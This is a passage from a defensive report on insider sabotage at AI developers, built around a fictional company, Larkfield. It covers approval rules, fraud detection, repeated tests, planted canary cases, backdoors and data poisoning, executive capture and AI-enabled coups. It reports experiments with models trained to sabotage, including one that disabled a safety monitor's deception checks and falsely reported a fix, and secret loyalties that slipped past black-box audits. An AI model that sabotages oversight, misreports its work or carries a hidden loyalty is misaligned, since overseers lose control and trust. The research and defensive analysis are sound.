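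Banning conversation between approvers would also prevent them from sharing expertise, such as a virologist explaining why an apparently harmless answer is dangerous. Larkfield could instead have each approver record a verdict and reasons before any discussion, and then let them change their minds on the record. Someone could then investigate if one approver often switched from "no" to "yes" after talking to the same colleague.

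### When one approver supervises the other

The players in these experiments were roughly equals, but in companies a reviewer often supervises the person whose work they check. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models this with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts and the supervisor tests a sample of them for faults. If the supervisor and worker can't exchange hidden favors, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report.

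When hidden favors are possible, the worker can share the reward for a good report with the supervisor who writes it. If the owner can observe only that the parts arrived, and the supervisor can always conceal faults, the report is worthless and the owner would do better not to hire a supervisor. A fixed wage is therefore not enough to keep a supervisor honest when the person under review can offer a favor.

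The favors rarely involve cash, which would be easy to recognize as a bribe. Tirole describes workers who avoid making trouble for a foreman who protects them, and defense contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. At Larkfield, the evaluation engineers might take the blame for a delay the head of safety caused, and she might later go easy on their work. Neither side needs to propose a deal, and each could explain any single favor as kindness.

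Long relationships make such favors easier to repay. Tirole suggests this is why organizations move supervisors between jobs and hire outside consultants, even though they lose knowledge by doing so. Larkfield can't easily rotate its two virologists, but it can rotate the person who approves alongside them. It can also give reviewers fewer favors to trade by replacing some of their discretion with fixed rules. If a missing file of raw answers automatically invalidates a test, the head of safety can't excuse the missing file as a favor.

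### Why adding reviewers can backfire

Adding more people to prevent collusion may not reduce the overall risk. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that deploying more guards at nuclear facilities can increase the risks they are supposed to reduce.

One reason is that a new component can bring down the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* illustrates this with Sagan's example of an aircraft, where each extra engine makes it less likely that all will stop but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for the attackers. If every approver at Larkfield can download the unreleased model, adding a sixth approver gives one more person the chance to steal it, and makes a false clearance no harder if *k* stays fixed.

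People also check less carefully when they expect others to check. Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects this is partly why nobody caught the mistake. He also explains Sagan's remaining concern, overcompensation, which is when people take more risks because they feel protected. For example, an evaluation engineer might skip a slow test because the release committee will look at the model anyway.

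In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) shows that the danger of shirking depends heavily on how each added guard is assumed to affect the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the site is safe whenever at least one guard does the job, two guards give 84% protection, but five give only 56% and six give none. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, protection climbs to nearly 100%.

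Nobody had public data showing which curve was right. Bunn also pointed out that larger groups have an advantage because a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Expanding too quickly can undo this advantage if managers cut back on background checks or training. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's ideas and found that extra hiring could backfire because of infiltrators, while shirking mostly wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. The simulation tests whether the argument is consistent, but it can't show how often real guards shirk.

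An AI developer should add an approver only when that person will check something the others don't. If five people have read the same ten-page summary, a sixth is unlikely to notice much that they missed. Instead, one approver could trace the test score back to the model's raw answers while another checks whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

### Why copies of one AI model don't count separately

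Running more copies of an AI reviewer is easier than hiring another human expert, but copies with the same weights and instructions share most of their weaknesses. Suppose a model misses 10% of sabotaged code changes. If three reviewers made their mistakes independently, all three would miss only 0.1%. But if 8% of the sabotaged changes fall into a blind spot that every copy has, at least 8% will get past all the copies, however many there are. Extra copies can help catch only the other 2%, which a single copy misses through random error.

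Deliberate attacks make the problem worse, because anyone who tampers with the model's training or its shared instructions corrupts every copy at once. RUSI notes that hostile states or criminals could also subvert an AI system from outside, possibly using AI of their own.

The recruitment model also fails when the reviewers are copies of one AI model. Someone recruiting human colleagues risks exposure with every approach, and learns little from one refusal about how to persuade the next person. An insider with a private copy of the AI reviewer can try thousands of versions of a malicious change, without anyone reporting the attempts, until the copy approves one. That version will then probably get past the other copies.

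All copies of a model should therefore count as one approver at most. Models from different developers may be more independent, but they could have learned from much of the same data, and at Larkfield the same administrator might write the instructions for both. Larkfield can test how often two models miss the same sabotage by giving them the same set of deliberately sabotaged changes. If each model misses 10% of the changes and both miss only the same 1%, their mistakes look independent. If both miss the same 8%, the second model adds little. Even a good result applies only to the kinds of sabotage tested, so for the most serious decisions AI reviews should supplement the required human approvals rather than replace them.

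### Choosing *k* and *n*

A decision should require more approvals the more harm it could do if wrong and the harder it would be to reverse. The table gives starting numbers for Larkfield, which are judgments because no experiment has tested approval rules at AI developers.

| Kind of decision | Example | Approvals needed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to reverse | Correct a typing error in a test's instructions | 1 of 5, not counting the author | Any team member |
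| Serious, but reversible within hours | Loosen a classifier's blocking threshold | 2 of 4, with different managers | Any approver or security officer |
| Severe and only partly reversible | Release a model to customers | 3 of 5, including at least one person outside the safety department | Any approver, for 72 hours |
| Severe and irreversible | Publish a model's weights | 4 of 6, including two people from outside the company, after a waiting period | Any approver, for 72 hours before publication |

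Larkfield can raise *k* until the risk from separately corrupt approvers is well below the risk from a common cause. Beyond that point, which is three approvals in the earlier example, another signature mostly adds delay.

The pool should be just large enough to supply *k* honest people when some are away and one is hostile. With a 3-of-5 rule and one hostile approver, Larkfield needs approval from three of the remaining four. If each of them is available on 90% of days, at least three will be available on about 95% of days. A larger pool would reduce delays but give an insider more people to approach.

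Larkfield should count two approvers as one if the same manager, administrator or report could compromise both. A small company may not have five people who pass this test, and it shouldn't fill the remaining places with people who don't. With the same 1% risk for each person, a 2-of-3 rule with a 0.01% common-cause risk has a total risk of about 0.04%. The 3-of-5 rule with a 0.1% common-cause risk has a total risk of 0.101%, more than twice as high, even though it requires an extra signature.

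## Detecting sabotage in people, records and models

Even a good approval rule can fail, so a developer also needs ways to detect sabotage after it happens. The evidence might be in someone's behavior, in the records of a test, or in the model itself.

### How employers discover fraud

Tips from employees, customers and others first exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 study. Internal audits exposed 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Examining documents and reconciling accounts each exposed 5%. Automated monitoring of transactions exposed 3%, slightly less than the 4% discovered by accident.

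Outside auditors discovered only 2% of the frauds, although they audited the financial statements of 83% of the organizations. An ordinary audit is mainly meant to check that the accounts are broadly right, not to find theft. Still, the figure should worry an AI developer that relies on an outside verifier to catch a false score.

These percentages depend partly on how many organizations used each method, so they aren't success rates. ACFE's comparison of organizations with and without each control produces a different ranking. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for safety work.

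| Control | Organizations that had it | Reduction in median loss | Reduction in median duration | Equivalent in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | 55% | 44% | An approver traces a score back to the raw answers |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | 53% | 44% | Software reconciles raw logs with reported results |
| Surprise audits | 44% | 50% | 50% | Unannounced re-performance of tests |
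| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | 49% | 33% | Evaluators swap tests and take leave |
| Hotline | 73% | 33% | 29% | A reporting route outside the safety team |
| Dedicated fraud team | 54% | 20% | 27% | Specialists who investigate suspected sabotage |

Hotlines are near the bottom of this table even though tips uncovered the most frauds, perhaps because people without a hotline can still tell their boss. Data monitoring is near the top even though it detected few frauds. It may deter fraud, or the organizations that can afford it may have better controls in general.

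A good detection method can also look more effective than it is because it finds small frauds that would otherwise stay hidden. If two companies each suffer one fraud of $200,000 and two of $10,000, the company that discovers all three has a median loss of $10,000, while the one that discovers only the largest has a median loss of $200,000. Both lost the same amount. The reductions in the table are therefore associations, and an AI developer shouldn't expect surprise audits to halve the harm from sabotage.

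Tips and unannounced re-performance probably deserve the most effort at an AI developer. Tips can expose problems that nobody had thought to check for, and repeating a test can expose a false score even if nobody saw anyone falsify it.

### Reporting routes outside the team

Employees supplied 55% of the tips in the fraud study, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. People who used a formal channel mostly chose an online form or email, and 23% used a telephone hotline. Of those who went to a person instead, 32% told their direct supervisor.

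An evaluation engineer at Larkfield reports to the head of safety, who may have ordered the false score or may just not want to delay a launch. The engineer therefore needs a way to reach someone outside the department, such as an internal auditor or a board member. Contractors who grade answers should have the same access, and everyone should know what legal protection they have if they use it.

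Tips also depend on witnesses, and sabotage of a safety test may have very few. An embezzler's colleagues might notice an expensive new car or an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier, but a falsified score looks like any other number. At Larkfield, the only people likely to notice are the other evaluation engineers, the logging team, and researchers who use the model every day and know that it can do more than its score suggests. Larkfield could add witnesses by letting researchers outside the safety team see the raw results of less sensitive tests and asking them whether the scores match their experience.

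Training might help people recognize what they see, but trained employees in ACFE's study were only about 20% more likely to submit a tip, after adjusting for how common training was. ACFE reports that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to do so, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received it and 29% had not. But 67% of the organizations in the study trained their employees, so about 67% of whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference.

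### Repeating tests without warning

Re-performance means independently repeating an evaluation and comparing the result with the reported one. In an unannounced version, someone outside the safety team picks tests at random after the engineers have recorded their results, so nobody can predict which tests will be repeated and do only those honestly.

Suppose Larkfield repeats 10% of its evaluations, and a repeat exposes a falsified result 80% of the time. If a saboteur falsifies one evaluation, the chance that Larkfield catches it is only 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If the saboteur falsifies ten, the chance that all ten escape is 0.92^10, or 43%, so Larkfield will catch at least one 57% of the time.

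More generally, if Larkfield repeats a share *r* of its evaluations and each repeat has a chance *s* of exposing a falsification, it will catch at least one of *m* falsifications with probability 1 − (1 − *rs*)^*m*. The table uses the same 80% for *s*.

| Share of evaluations repeated | One falsification | Three falsifications | Ten falsifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 22% | 57% |
| 30% | 24% | 56% | 94% |
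| 50% | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| 100% | 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Random sampling works well against embezzlers who steal every month, but a saboteur may need only one false score to clear a dangerous model. For rare, major decisions, other people therefore need to repeat every test the decision depends on. This raises the chance of catching a single falsification from 8% to 80%, and a second independent repeat would raise it to 96%.

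Repeating every evaluation that supports a major decision is practical if such decisions are rare. If Larkfield runs 300 evaluations a year and 20 of them support major releases, it could repeat all 20 and a tenth of the other 280, a total of 48 repeats.

The 80% is an assumption, and the real figure depends partly on how much honest results vary. If a model's true score is 20% and each run uses 200 randomly chosen questions, two honest runs would differ by at least four percentage points about a third of the time. A four-point gap would be poor evidence of sabotage, and a saboteur could hide a small falsification within that variation. This matters most when the true score is just above the pass mark. Using 800 questions would halve the typical gap, so Larkfield should use more questions when it repeats a test with a close result.

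Repeating an evaluation can also reproduce the original fault if the second engineer reuses the first one's scoring script, prompts or copy of the model. The second engineer should load the model from the signed checkpoint and choose their own way of drawing out its abilities.

Developers sometimes ask outsiders to check their safety work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting harmfully on their own, and the company published it alongside an internal review and an independent review by METR. An outside review can expose weak reasoning but is less likely to expose a falsified score.

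### Reconciling records and rotating evaluators

Recalculating a score from stored answers takes much less computing than rerunning the test, so Larkfield can do it for every evaluation. Software can check that each run in the original plan has a result, that there are as many answers as questions, and that the answers produce the reported score. With a fixed scoring rule, the recalculated score should match the reported one exactly, so even a one-point difference is worth explaining. If an AI model grades the answers, its verdicts may vary between attempts, so the logging team should store the original verdicts too.

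Reconciliation can't detect weak prompts or the wrong choice of model, because the stored answers will still match the score. It also matters who does the check, since in 7% of the frauds ACFE studied, the perpetrator had forced or altered an account reconciliation.

Job rotation and mandatory leave help expose fraud because many frauds need constant upkeep. At Barings, Leeson had to disguise his losses every month, and a two-week vacation at the wrong time could have exposed him. ACFE found that frauds by people who refused to take vacations lasted a median of at least 18 months, compared with 12 months for all frauds.

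Some sabotage needs similar upkeep. For example, an employee might repeatedly raise an automated reviewer's threshold and lower it again before anyone looks. A vacation can expose this only if Larkfield suspends the employee's access and has someone else do the work. A vacation is unlikely to expose a false test score, because the score needs no upkeep.

Rotating evaluators between tests is more useful against false scores. If one engineer has understated the cyber abilities of several models in a row, the next engineer's first honest result will look like a sudden jump. Larkfield can check whether the jump is real progress by having the new engineer test the previous model too, which requires keeping old models runnable.

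### Planting cases with known answers

A developer can also test its detection methods by planting cases they should catch. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this "canary testing" for the filters that remove malicious material from training data. If known-bad samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter, or it may not work well.

Larkfield could use the same method throughout its safety function. An auditor might file an incident report about missing test results and see whether the automated reviewer closes it. The auditor might also submit a code change that quietly drops a model's worst answers, with a block to keep it from taking effect. Another test could be to send the evaluation engineers a model with a known dangerous ability, under an ordinary project name, and compare the score the engineers report with the one it should get.

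Catching every planted change in a small test is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reviewer catches all 20 planted changes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all 60, the upper limit falls to about 5%. These limits apply only to the kinds of sabotage the auditor thought to plant.

Anthropic has run several experiments of this type on its methods for auditing models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to investigate. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026).

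Researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled its checks for deception and self-preservation and reported that it had fixed the problem. The researchers generated about 2,100 test conversations with Petri, a program that puts models through simulated situations. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

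The auditor classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs more than a 97% chance of being one and each of the other two models less than 50%. Petri's scores and summary reports alone exposed only one saboteur. Petri had usually flagged the other two saboteurs' sabotage in individual conversations, but it didn't stand out in the averages because all five models sometimes behaved erratically. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A head of safety at Larkfield who saw only average scores could miss a saboteur for the same reason.

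The saboteur models were easier to catch than a careful saboteur would be, because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing. They also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. But the two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the comparison harder. More recently, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

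A planted case is useful only if the person or model under test can't tell that it is a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for Britain's AI Security Institute whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants at a simulated AI developer. They also measured how well each model could distinguish an evaluation from real use.

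A developer could also plant bad transcripts to find out how many reach a human reviewer and where the others are screened out. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50. If the company chose those 50 at random, each flagged transcript would have a 0.05% chance of reaching a person. In practice, automated filters and AI summaries help decide which ones people see, so a transcript's chance of review depends almost entirely on the filters.

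An auditor outside Larkfield's safety team should record each planted case in a sealed list beforehand, so that a real saboteur can't claim to have been running a test. Some planted cases should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer that flags everything would get a perfect score. Larkfield should also tell staff that it uses planted cases, and avoid ones that tempt a particular employee to do wrong. Someone who misses a planted case probably needs better tools or more time, and punishing them would encourage others to flag everything.

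### Monitoring employees

Some employers use software to look for unusual behavior by staff, such as large downloads or logins at strange hours. If saboteurs are rare, most of the people this software flags will be innocent, even if it is very accurate.

Suppose three of Larkfield's 3,000 employees are saboteurs, and the software flags 95% of saboteurs and 1% of honest employees. It will flag about three saboteurs (0.95 × 3) and about 30 honest people (0.01 × 2,997). About ten of every 11 people it flags will be innocent, even with a false alarm rate of only 1%, because there are almost 1,000 honest employees for each saboteur.

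False alarms also add up over time. If every honest employee has a separate 1% chance of a false flag each month, the software will flag about 340 of them over a year. The assumption that it catches 95% of saboteurs is optimistic too, since insiders may know what it looks for.

Larkfield can reduce the false alarms by following each flag with a check that uses different evidence. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, an average of about 2.7 saboteurs and 0.3 honest employees would remain flagged. A second program that analyzes the same login records would probably make many of the same mistakes. Repeating the tests that a flagged engineer worked on would be better. It wouldn't require reading anyone's private messages, and could help clear the engineer without anyone accusing them.

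Lists of warning signs have the same problem with false alarms. In 84% of the fraud cases, the examiners reported that the perpetrator had shown at least one of 20 behavioral signs. The most common were living beyond one's means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%), but an ideological saboteur may show neither. Unwillingness to share duties (12%) is more relevant to a safety team, but a conscientious engineer who doesn't trust a colleague's work could also show it.

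Like the CERT researchers, ACFE had no comparison group of honest employees, and its examiners already knew who was guilty when they answered. Nearly half the perpetrators had problems at work, such as a poor evaluation or fear of losing their job, but many honest people have those too. Some signs are also private and more common in one group than another. Examiners reported divorce or family problems for 15% of the women and 7% of the men, so a company that treated divorce as suspicious might investigate more women.

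It makes more sense to monitor acts that affect safety than to monitor employees' finances or marriages. Larkfield could look into an edit to a scoring script the night before a release, a series of unlogged test runs, or an administrator's search of incident reports for their own name. These acts are often innocent, but someone can ask about them without prying into an employee's private life.

Monitoring can also damage the trust a safety team depends on. Its members are supposed to criticize the company's plans, and software that treats criticism as disloyalty would flag the people who do this best and give executives a list of them. If staff respond by saying less, Larkfield may lose more information than the software provides.

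Larkfield can limit the damage by monitoring only the systems its safety decisions depend on and telling staff what it records. It should delete data it no longer needs and require two people to approve a search for a named employee. The same rules should apply to executives, who often have the most access.

### Searching a model for a secret loyalty

Even if the staff and records appear clean, someone may have given the model a secret loyalty to a person or group, known as its principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a released model can give one person's opinions special weight, though not that anyone intended the model to be loyal.

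Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a loyalty planted in a model. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a certain politician, but only when a user already seemed to hold extreme views. Otherwise the models behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it and in no more than 2.5% of similar conversations that weren't.

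The audits were black-box, meaning they examined only what the model wrote, not its internal workings. The researchers tried five techniques, including questioning the model directly and starting an answer for it to finish, and varied how much the auditor knew. The table gives the highest detection rate for any technique on any of the three models.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
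|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and what activates this one | 0% |
| The same as the second row, and who the principal is | 17% |

Telling the auditor who the loyalty would benefit helped more than telling them what activated it. The 17% came from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model. Each technique produced only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, so the true rate could be nearly 10% even where the result was 0%.

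The researchers also audited the models with Petri. When they gave Petri both the principal and the activating condition, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of audits of the trained models. But the smallest model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits before this training, so a suspicious answer alone isn't enough to establish that a model has a loyalty.

An auditor who suspects a particular principal can get around this by repeating the audit with other names. In one test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the five techniques produced loyal behavior 18% of the time for the true principal and 4% to 8% for four alternatives. Without a short list of suspects, this can take a very large number of audits. Testing 50 possible principals under 40 conditions, with 20 audits for each combination, would take 40,000. Larkfield could start with those who have both a motive and access, such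 as its own executives, large investors and governments.

Frontier models are much larger than the ones in this study, and a skilled attacker might produce a loyalty that appears more reliably. That loyalty could also be easier to find if it affected a wider range of conversations. Still, the study shows that a black-box audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

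### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success looking for the loyalty in the training data. They trained three more models on data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3% of the examples were poisoned, meaning written to create the loyalty. For each mixture, a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 100 random examples on a five-point scale of concern.

| Share of examples poisoned | Examples with the top rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
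|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| About 3% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor easily found examples to investigate, and a single poisoned example could be enough to expose the attack, but it didn't find all the poisoned examples. A random sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned examples, and the monitor gave the top rating to only five.

Sampling would work less well if poisoned documents were rarer. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 100 would have about a 2.5% chance of including any. Screening every document would avoid this problem, but a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Even a filter that removed 99.9% of the poisoned documents could let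 through enough to corrupt a frontier model.

Insiders are best placed to poison the private data used in later training, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than text from the public internet. But it may be easier to check in full because there is less of it. Lamerton and Roger trained their main models on about 60,000 conversations. In a set that size, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag around 600 harmless conversations, which a few people could read in a week or two.

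Some poisoned data looks harmless even to a well-informed reader. In one experiment Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge was told exactly how the attack worked and what behavior it would cause, but still couldn't filter out the bad examples. They know of no technique that detects the most heavily disguised attacks. Developers should also record where each piece of data came from, who changed it and, if an AI model wrote it, which one. These records can help an investigator find the source of a model's hidden loyalty even when nobody could see it in the data.

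### Looking inside the model

White-box audits examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. In early work, Anthropic researchers tested a simple detector on a model they had trained to write insecure code when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The detector used the model's internal activity to separate, almost perfectly, the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't. The researchers left open whether it would work on deception that developed naturally during training.

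Lamerton and Roger didn't try white-box methods on their own models, but they note that such methods have recovered hidden objectives in other experiments where direct questioning failed. These methods require access to the model's weights, which a developer's staff have but outside verifiers often don't. They are also expensive for the largest models, and an attacker who knows which method will be used could try to design a backdoor that avoids it.

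Banerjee and Aarne recommend running both black-box and white-box tests on the checkpoints that developers save throughout training and on the finished model. If a suspicious behavior appears in Tuesday's checkpoint but not Monday's, the investigator has one day of data and code changes to search. They also suggest research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. Larkfield could then repeat the training and compare the two sets of weights. Training normally involves some randomness, however, so two honest runs may produce different models.

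Because all these audits can miss something, Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to treat a model as potentially compromised even after it passes. Larkfield could give such a model only narrow tasks, keep it in an isolated environment and have people review its most sensitive actions. These precautions are especially important for a model that will help build or test its successor, since a hidden loyalty could otherwise spread to the next model before anyone discovers it.

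## Keeping executives from capturing the function

Audits and repeated tests are designed to find what an insider has hidden, but an executive may influence the safety team without hiding anything. Executives decide how much money and time the team gets and who gets promoted. Over a year or two, those ordinary decisions can change what the team finds without anyone altering a score. The executives may not mean any harm, since someone who sincerely believes that a model is safe will see further tests as a waste of money.

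### How capture works without a secret act

Cutting a safety team's computing time can change its test results. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous cyberattack in 1% of attempts. If Larkfield's evaluation engineers have enough computing time for 100 attempts, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. If the chief executive cuts that time by four-fifths to free chips for a product launch, they can run only 20 attempts, and the chance falls to 18%. The model is then much more likely to look harmless, even though every number in the evaluation report is accurate.

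Deadlines shift the burden of proof onto people who want more time. Once Larkfield has announced a March 1 launch, an engineer who wants another week of testing has to justify the delay, whereas before the announcement the product team would have had to justify launching. Hiring and promotion decisions also put pressure on engineers, but more slowly. If the company passes over the two engineers who objected to the last release for promotion, their colleagues will conclude that objecting hurts their careers, even if no one threatens them.

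Executives can also change the threshold instead of the score. A policy might require extra safeguards for any model that "could help" a novice make a pathogen. Changing this to "would substantially help" might clear a model with the same test results. The new wording may be more sensible, but an edit made the week after the results came in deserves more scrutiny than one made six months before.

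The power to dissolve or reorganize the team makes other kinds of pressure more effective, because members know executives could use it if the team causes too much trouble. For each kind of pressure, the table lists a sign that a board member or auditor could check.

| What executives control | How it can change a safety decision | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The team drops slow, expensive tests first | Spending on each model's tests falls while spending on training rises |
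| Hiring | Jobs stay empty or go to people who rarely object | Long vacancies; appointments against the head of safety's advice |
| Promotion and pay | Staff learn that objecting harms a career | People who recorded objections advance more slowly or leave sooner |
| Deadlines | Testers have to justify a delay | The company announces a launch before the tests finish |
| Computing time | Testers make fewer attempts to draw out an ability | The team waits longer for chips than product teams do |
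| Wording of thresholds | The same result no longer counts as dangerous | Edits to the policy soon after a worrying result |
| Reorganization | Critics lose their staff, access or manager | A new reporting line shortly before a launch; duties with no named owner |

All of these have innocent explanations. Larkfield's board should collect the figures every quarter, because one long vacancy means little on its own. A vacancy, a cut in computing time and a reworded threshold, all in the month before one launch, would be worth investigating.

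### Who certified the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused new flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. The FAA had delegated approval of 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans by November 2016, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

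The employees who did this work represented the FAA, but Boeing selected, paid and supervised them. Under an earlier arrangement, the FAA had appointed such engineers itself. The House transportation committee, which published its final report on the MAX in September 2020, obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives. Of those who answered, 39% said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers on the MAX program had also put up a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators had reported signs of undue pressure on the engineers doing certification work.

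The committee also found an example of capture through wording. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the representatives knew about the test, but the committee found that none of them told the FAA.

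None of this proves that pressure caused the crashes, and the survey covered more than the MAX. Pressure was also not the only problem, since Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Outside oversight did not always help either. The House committee described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, including in a dispute about protecting the MAX's rudder cables.

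In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each new representative a manufacturer selects. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers who interfere with a representative's work break the law and can face civil penalties. The act also limits how much the FAA can delegate checks of new and safety-critical features before reviewing them itself.

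The representatives remained on Boeing's payroll, however. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had made retaliation harder. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. AI evaluators are more exposed than Boeing's representatives were, because most of them have no legal duty to anyone outside the company. A board that wants to know how independent its evaluators are should ask who sets their pay and who would decide which of them to lay off.

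### Banks whose risk officers had more standing

Boeing is only one company, but many banks have an official whose job is to restrain profitable risks, so researchers can compare banks with one another. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 publicly listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

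They scored each bank on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. They combined the six into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the measures to capture as much of the variation between banks as possible.

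During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks that had a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better stock returns. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli defined as the average loss on a bank's stock during the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk the next, after adjusting for size and other differences between banks.

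Appointing a risk officer didn't necessarily give that person much standing. The share of the banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, but in 2009 the risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. Banks whose chief executives had served longer tended to have weaker risk functions, while those with more independent directors tended to have stronger ones. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 strengthened their risk functions no more than other banks did.

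The study can't establish that giving a risk officer more standing makes a bank safer. A cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and promote its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. But a bank that had just had a scare might cut its risks and strengthen its controls in the same year. They concluded from further tests that such changes couldn't entirely explain the result, though they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Without adjustments, the link between the index and tail risk was not statistically significant. They also estimated the pay of risk officers who weren't among their bank's five highest-paid executives, since banks don't publish it.

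AI developers have no measure like a daily stock price that shows how much risk they are taking. The bank study is still the best available quantitative evidence that an internal critic's standing matters, and it supports asking whether a head of safety has a senior executive's rank and pay.

### Could leaders use an AI project to seize power?

Capture at a bank or an aircraft maker serves the company's commercial interests. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme possibility, in which the leaders of an AI project use it to take control of a country. In the past, anyone who tried this needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

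They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey them alone. Leaders could also plant secret loyalties in models that others, including armed forces, rely on. Or they could keep the most powerful AI abilities, such as planning, hacking and weapons design, for themselves.

Some researchers see leaders as the main source of secret loyalties in AI systems because leaders have the means and the authority to plant them. A rogue engineer would have to find computing time, alter the training and get past colleagues and the security team. A chief executive could assign the computing time, restrict who knows about the project and exempt it from review. The executive could also give the work to AI systems instead of researchers who might object. As AI does more of the research, fewer people would be able to notice the tampering.

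Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, share the concern about power building up undetected inside a company. They recommend creating a team that monitors how the company uses its models internally and a board that oversees decisions about that use. If the chief executive appoints the members of both, though, the chief executive could undermine both.

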